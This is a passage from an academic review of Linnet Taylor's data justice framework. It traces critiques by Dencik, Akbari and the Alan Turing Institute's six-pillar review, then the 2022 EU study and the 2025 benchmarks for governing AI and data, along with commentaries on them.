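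Taylor had made a similar complaint about data protection in 2019. She has also raised concerns about companies performing public functions. One of her examples was Google, which was marketing urban analytics and payment systems to cities in ways that changed who was supposed to provide public transport. Giving each passenger rights over their travel data would not settle whether Google should have that role. Taylor's question about legitimacy at least addresses that issue directly.

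Even so, other people can use her pillars for purposes she did not intend. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero wrote in 2022 that some of the pillars had entered debates about data governance, including proposals for data trusts, in which an independent intermediary stands between people and those who collect their data. In 2025, Dencik included data trusts in her account of the focus on individual rights. The second pillar seems especially easy to adapt, because a company could present a small payment for someone's data as their share of the data's benefits. Taylor's rule against selling data from unavoidable dealings with the state would block some of these bargains, but not those between a shop and its customers.

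Dencik takes the idea of "rescuing" justice from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who would see a wider gap. Cohen objected to theories that confine justice to public institutions, and thought it should apply to human relationships throughout society. Taylor's test for visibility relies on the social contract, which works best for dealings between citizens and the state. The test is less useful for deciding what an employer may record about its staff.

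Still, Dencik's own evidence shows that individual rights can help. Campaigners in the Netherlands won a court case against SyRI, a data-driven welfare system, because the court found that it infringed human rights. Dencik acknowledges that a human rights approach can cover many parts of people's lives, but she objects that it has traditionally favoured civil and political rights over social and economic ones, and that digital rights campaigners have often focused more on privacy and free expression than on racism and poverty. This criticism applies less to Taylor's framework, since she began with people who lacked welfare and official recognition.

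### People who can neither leave nor object

Azadeh Akbari argues in *The politics of data justice* that many proposals for participation give people who dislike an arrangement only two choices, to leave it or to try to change it by speaking up. The economist Albert Hirschman called these exit and voice. Akbari is criticizing the field, in which she distinguishes five approaches, including one based on capabilities, as Taylor's is.

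The description fits much of Taylor's framework. Withdrawing from a database and refusing a technology are forms of exit, while challenging bias and joining a public debate are forms of voice. Both depend on a state that tolerates them, and the Rohingya did not have such a state in Myanmar. Taylor's idea of legitimacy gives outsiders good grounds to condemn a scheme like Myanmar's identity cards, but it gives the people subject to the scheme no way to stop it.

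Akbari also objects that scholars treat the subjects of data justice as universal decision-makers whom datafication does not change. This is a serious problem for any theory that relies on participation, because a person whom the state has registered as a noncitizen may lose standing to complain about the register. Akbari goes further and describes dehumanisation as integral to datafication. That claim is harder to reconcile with Gangadharan and Niklas's study, in which minority groups wanted more data about themselves because they expected it to help them gain equal treatment.

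People can also lack exit and voice where the government is not authoritarian. Taylor pointed to organisations that test biometric identification on refugees, and to the World Food Programme's partnership with the data analysis company Palantir. She expected successful experiments of this kind to spread to identification systems worldwide. A refugee who refuses to register may go without food, and may have nobody to complain to. Protection is the part of Taylor's framework that could help most, but only if it comes from an authority independent of whoever holds the data.

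## Citation, use in policy and the 2025 revision for AI

Several researchers who drew on Taylor's article kept her definition but used their own categories, as Masiero and Das did in their study of ration shops in Karnataka. Leslie and colleagues list other studies of data justice, including work on policing in Iran, activism in South Africa, Indigenous agriculture in Africa and humanitarian work after the Nepal earthquake. The list shows how far the subject had spread by 2022, but not how much of this research depends on the three pillars.

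Governments publish data for anyone to reuse, and scholars of public administration expect it to give citizens "vision" (information about what the government does) and "voice" (some influence over it). Santoro, Chandrasekhar and Milan (2026), in *Open data meets data justice*, argue that it often gives them neither. Much of the data on New York City's portal, for instance, may not address what matters most to residents. Santoro et al. use Taylor's 2017 article and work from Cardiff to ask who decides what data exists and who benefits from it. They combine this with social equity, a value that public administrators already accept, and call the result "open data justice". The paper extends Taylor's ideas in theory but does not test her pillars on a case.

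Two of its examples still fit the pillars well. In Massachusetts, a project called Chemicals in the Creek turned government records of water pollution breaches into physical displays, so that people could understand them without analysing a dataset. Taylor's second pillar calls for this kind of share in data's benefits. The other example is from early in Donald Trump's second term, when US agencies reportedly altered or removed public datasets on health and the environment, including some that mentioned "LGBTQ" or "women". Taylor wrote mainly about people whom governments had never properly counted, but withdrawing figures on people who had been counted also damages their access to representation.

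Taylor's case for joining positive and negative rights closely parallels advice on regulating AI. In *Equitable Data Governance In The Age Of AI*, Gillwald, Rodrigues and colleagues argue that regulators concentrate on preventing breaches of privacy and security and on penalising those responsible. They consider this necessary but not enough to produce just results. Alison Gillwald, of Research ICT Africa, also belonged to the Data Governance Working Group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body founded in 2020. That group worked with the Alan Turing Institute on the most detailed examination of Taylor's framework by other scholars.

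### The Turing review

For this review, Leslie and colleagues surveyed outsiders online about Taylor's definition. They circulated the link on social media and through existing networks, and received 28 responses from 13 countries, mostly from the United Kingdom, Chile and Uganda. Ten respondents strongly agreed that the definition captured what they understood by data justice, 16 agreed and 2 were undecided.

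The survey is weak evidence of public support. Of the 28 respondents, 21 held an advanced degree and the other seven had completed post-secondary school. The total also includes the project's 12 partner organisations, which may account for more than two-fifths of the answers. People who choose to answer a survey about data justice probably have some sympathy with the idea already, and few of them are likely to resemble the uncounted people Taylor's argument starts from.

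The respondents' comments are more useful than their scores. They liked the definition because it was short and clear, put people first and included fairness. But some found it too broad, and noted that it did not explain what fairness, visibility, representation or treatment meant. Others said that it:

- treated people as passive objects of data collection and overlooked their agency
- left out colonialism and the other historical causes of inequality
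- disregarded communities and organisations, which data can also affect
- omitted responsibility for how data is used, as well as people's understanding and consent.

Some of these complaints arise because the definition is only one sentence long. Several respondents, for example, wanted it to mention non-discrimination, which is already Taylor's third pillar. Leslie and colleagues nevertheless cite the survey as evidence that a framework built on visibility, engagement with technology and non-discrimination may not be nuanced enough. The survey question they describe presented only the definition, so their case against the pillars has to rest on their own arguments, which are stronger than the survey.

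The survey's respondents also changed their answers after seeing examples of activism from around the world. They chose three words to describe data justice before seeing the examples, then chose again afterwards. Access, inclusion and representation were among the common choices in the first round but dropped out of the ten most common in the second, while power, sovereignty and agency came in. The examples may have taught respondents something, or simply suggested what the researchers had in mind. Either way, the prominence of "power" is partly a result of the order of the questions.

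### Where, when and who

Leslie and colleagues criticize early data justice research, including Taylor's project, for framing both problems and remedies in Western academic terms. The research contained little about traditions in which a person is understood through relationships and community, such as Ubuntu in southern Africa. A right to withdraw one's own record makes good sense if the individual is the natural holder of claims, but less sense to a community that regards information about its members as shared.

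Taylor is a partial exception, because she began with lower-income countries and wanted fieldwork to determine what people there cared about. The review acknowledges that she called for a more global approach. But she brought the capabilities approach and the social contract to that fieldwork instead of starting from local concepts, and a researcher who asks people about privacy and autonomy may miss a concern that fits neither.

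The second criticism concerns "data epochalism", Leslie and colleagues' term for the belief that the present period of datafication is unprecedented. They point out that slaveholders in the United States used detailed records to extract more labour from the people they enslaved, and that racialised social statistics supported eugenics in the nineteenth century. Someone who dates the problem from the spread of mobile phones is likely to look for remedies in the governance of phones and databases, while a longer history also suggests remedies such as reparations and the return of land or resources.

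This is a fair criticism of the scope of Taylor's framework, but it matters more for some problems than others. A history of colonial land registration could explain why tenants are missing from a digital register and support their claim to land as well as to a corrected entry. Colonial history would add less to a dispute over whether a phone company may sell last month's location records.

The review therefore proposes to "relocate" data justice in three respects: where its ideas come from, when its history begins and who contributes to it. The first applies within countries as well as between them. Leslie and colleagues warn that attention to global divides can hide injustices in rich countries, such as those suffered by gig workers whose work is controlled by an algorithm. They also admit that a project run from a Western institution could reproduce the hierarchy it criticises, with London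 as the centre from which data justice spreads to everyone else.

### Six pillars instead of three

Leslie and colleagues offer six pillars in place of Taylor's three: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. They describe these as guides for reflection rather than a definition, because they think the meaning of data justice depends on context.

Their main objection to the visibility pillar is that it covers only part of how power works. Some power is easy to see, as when an agency uses a risk score to decide who gets a service. But a company can lobby for weak regulation so that a stricter rule is never considered. People may also accept an arrangement because they cannot imagine another one, or because experts have made it seem normal. Someone with ideal control over who sees their records could still have no influence over any of this.

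Leslie and colleagues object to Taylor's second pillar because adopting a technology, benefiting from it and opting out of it are all rather passive. People might also design a system together, set technical standards or decide what is worth building. The participation pillar adds these activities. Suppose a city plans to install cameras that count pedestrians. Under Taylor's pillar, residents could ask for a share of the benefits and for some way to avoid the cameras. Leslie and colleagues would have them help decide whether the city needs a count at all.

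Equity begins at the same early stage. If a project's purpose is oppressive, better data cannot make it just, so developers should ask whether to collect the data before they ask how to make it accurate. This pillar also covers what the data measures. Leslie and colleagues draw on Indigenous studies to warn about statistics that describe a group only through the "5 D's": disparity, deprivation, disadvantage, dysfunction and difference. Such figures may be correct and may help a community get funding, but if nobody collects any others, officials will know the community only by its problems. Taylor's idea of access to representation does not separate being counted from being counted only in terms of problems, although her definition leaves room for the distinction because it refers to how people are represented.

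In the review, access goes beyond representation to include access to data, research capacity, the benefits of data work and the capabilities people need to flourish. On this point the six pillars are similar to Taylor's framework, which had already adopted the capabilities approach.

The larger set of pillars identifies more of what can go wrong but is harder to use as a test. An outsider can show that an organisation has failed to provide a way to opt out, whereas it is much less clear when an organisation has failed to reflect on power. Leslie and colleagues accept this by presenting the pillars as prompts, but prompts do little to constrain a developer who answers every question without changing anything.

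The Turing team turned its six pillars into practical material that keeps Taylor's definition of data justice as a starting point but mostly drops her three pillars. The AI Standards Hub's series *Data justice in practice guides* (2023) has one guide each for policymakers, affected communities and developers. The guide for developers, *Data Justice in Practice*, mentions Taylor's pillars in its history of the field, but its questions for developers follow the six. These questions cover a project from planning to use and monitoring. A companion collection, *Data Justice Stories* (2022), also labels its cases by the six pillars. The cases include a Venezuelan identity card that serves as a government payment system and a movement for Indigenous data sovereignty in Aotearoa New Zealand.

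### Advice to the European Parliament

Taylor's own team was revising the framework at about the same time. The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology asked the Global Data Justice project for a study of EU data policy, which Joan Lopez Solano, Aaron Martin, Siddharth de Souza and Linnet Taylor published in July 2022. Legislators wanted to hear from the project, but the Parliament used the study as background material and did not adopt its opinions.

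In *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* (2022), Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues argued that AI changes the problem because ordinary people cannot build it from the bottom up. Developing and deploying AI systems generally takes wealthy and powerful organisations, most of which rely on large commercial computing infrastructure. Better individual choices about data would leave that concentration of power largely intact. The researchers therefore asked how AI could contribute to public goods, and concluded that governments should move power over AI systems and their data towards civil society and democratic institutions.

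Lopez Solano and colleagues found that EU law deals separately with harms that people experience together. A platform might violate users' rights, build a monopoly and trade unfairly at the same time, but data protection, competition law and consumer law each address only part of this. They proposed an overarching set of constitutional aims, which would limit the power of public bodies and of companies performing public functions. Legislators could then test each new law by whether it balances power and gives people the means to challenge it. The proposal develops Taylor's earlier worry about companies taking over the work of the state into a legal framework.

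The study also proposed sharing oversight with municipalities, associations and interest groups. Many harms from AI are small and become apparent only as complaints build up. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects applicants for rented flats. Each applicant sees one refusal and has little reason to suspect the tool, but a tenants' association that hears from 40 of them might notice a pattern. The proposal therefore makes it clearer who could challenge bias.

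### From pillars to benchmarks

The study judged data governance by four benchmarks, and Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*, presented the same four as a reformulation of her 2017 agenda. The article has the same four authors and came out online in January 2025. The benchmarks are:

1. preserving and strengthening public infrastructures and public goods
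2. inclusiveness
3. contestability and accountability
4. global responsibility.

Taylor and colleagues use the three pillars to assess models for governing data. They identify three ideas behind current policy: that data is an asset to trade, that law should distinguish personal from non-personal data, and that data is a strategic resource for the state. They also examine six practical models. In a public data trust, a trustee manages data for the public's benefit. Members of a data cooperative pool their data and govern it jointly, while a data commons treats data as a shared resource with rules for its use. In data collaboratives, companies and public bodies share data for an agreed purpose. Personal data sovereignty gives control to individuals, and Indigenous data sovereignty gives it to Indigenous peoples.

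The benchmarks can be applied to a hypothetical cooperative of delivery couriers who pool their trip records to check whether an app pays them fairly. The cooperative does well on inclusiveness if every courier can join and vote, and on contestability if members can overturn decisions and hold managers accountable for them. But the members might vote to sell the records to a property company, which would add nothing to public goods and could harm residents who have no vote. One weakness of a commons is that, if anyone may use the data, the company with the most computing power will probably gain the most from it, as Johnson warned about open data in 2014.

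Under the benchmarks, no model passes simply because of its legal form, so setting up a trust no longer counts as an achievement in itself. Lopez Solano and colleagues had already concluded that trusts, cooperatives and commons are relevant only in relation to particular goals, and that all can be misused. They wrote that large technology companies had used trusts and similar arrangements in other regions to gain control over data's potential public value. They recommended that authorities first choose a public good, such as fair access to housing or education, and then pick the tool. This helps with a problem the Cardiff researchers had raised, that policymakers could adopt data trusts without adopting the rest of data justice.

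The 2025 revision mainly changes what the framework evaluates. The 2017 pillars set out what people can claim, while the benchmarks describe what a system of governance should be like. The benchmarks are therefore better suited to group harms. For example, a lender that avoids a whole district can fail a test of inclusiveness or accountability even if it has violated nobody's privacy.

Parts of the pillars carry over. The ability to challenge bias becomes contestability, and a share in data's benefits becomes a concern with public goods. Representation broadens from having a record to having one's interests count when others make decisions. The international ambition in the 2017 article's title becomes a separate benchmark. For this benchmark, the 2022 study recommended two existing sets of principles. Under FAIR, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, while CARE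 covers collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The study used CARE where power over data is unequal, because openness then tends to favour those who already have more power.

The negative claims are less visible in the four benchmarks, none of which names privacy or the freedom to refuse a technology. A public health database could be well funded, inclusive and open to challenge, and still give patients no way to leave it. A patient could contest that rule and lose. Under Taylor's 2017 framework, the patient would at least have a recognised claim to withdraw. The benchmarks therefore work better as an addition to the pillars than as a replacement, since they help a legislator compare a trust with a cooperative but not a person deciding whether to hand over a fingerprint, who still needs the pillars.

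### The commentaries and the reply

Two members of the original Cardiff group published commentaries on the article in the same journal, *Dialogues on Digital Society*. Both welcomed the benchmarks and thought they needed more politics, but the two commentators meant different things by this.

In *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance*, Hintz (2025) asked how the people affected would take part. He agreed that a seat in a data cooperative is valuable, but thought citizens also need influence over which AI systems a government deploys and the norms behind those decisions. A government chooses, for instance, to use AI to look for benefit fraud but not tax evasion, even though a well-governed dataset could serve either purpose.

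Hintz drew on the Data Justice Lab's research into citizens' juries and similar exercises in Britain, in which a small group studies an issue and makes recommendations. Participants without expertise discussed data and AI in enough depth to reach their own positions, and some of their recommendations directly affected policy. This lends support to Taylor's reliance on public reasoning, because it suggests that ordinary people can debate the data market, despite its opacity, if they have time and information. But the organisers usually kept the power to decide, and they framed the discussion, so they could steer it towards accepting a use of data. Hintz therefore wanted such exercises alongside community activism and civil society campaigns, which have helped get governments to change or abandon some AI systems.

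Dencik (2025), in *What role can governance play in data justice?*, had a more basic doubt. She called the benchmarks ambitious and considered, but argued that powerful interests pressing for unrestricted AI development had pushed governance itself to the margins. She thought benchmarks become meaningful only if they take account of this and connect with political mobilisation. An example in Hintz's commentary supports her. In January 2025, the month Taylor's article appeared, the British government promised to "turbocharge AI" and stop "blockers" from getting in the way of growth. Such a government might hold a citizens' jury and ignore its conclusions.

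Dencik's point implies that the benchmarks can achieve only so much alone, but they can still be useful to a movement. Campaigners who oppose a system eventually have to say what they would accept instead, and the benchmarks give them something to ask for. They are less helpful for planning how to win, which they were not really designed for.

In September 2025 Taylor, de Souza and their two co-authors replied with *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*. They considered whether the "AI wars" had made data governance obsolete, and what arguments there were for contesting its capture and current limitations. The "also" widens the claim made in the first title. The wider claim seems right, because control over data is strongest early on. A hospital can set conditions before it lets a company train a model on its scans, and may be able to insist on a low price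 for the finished product. If it hands over the scans without conditions, rules about data will do little to stop the company from charging what it likes, and the hospital will need competition law or a public alternative.
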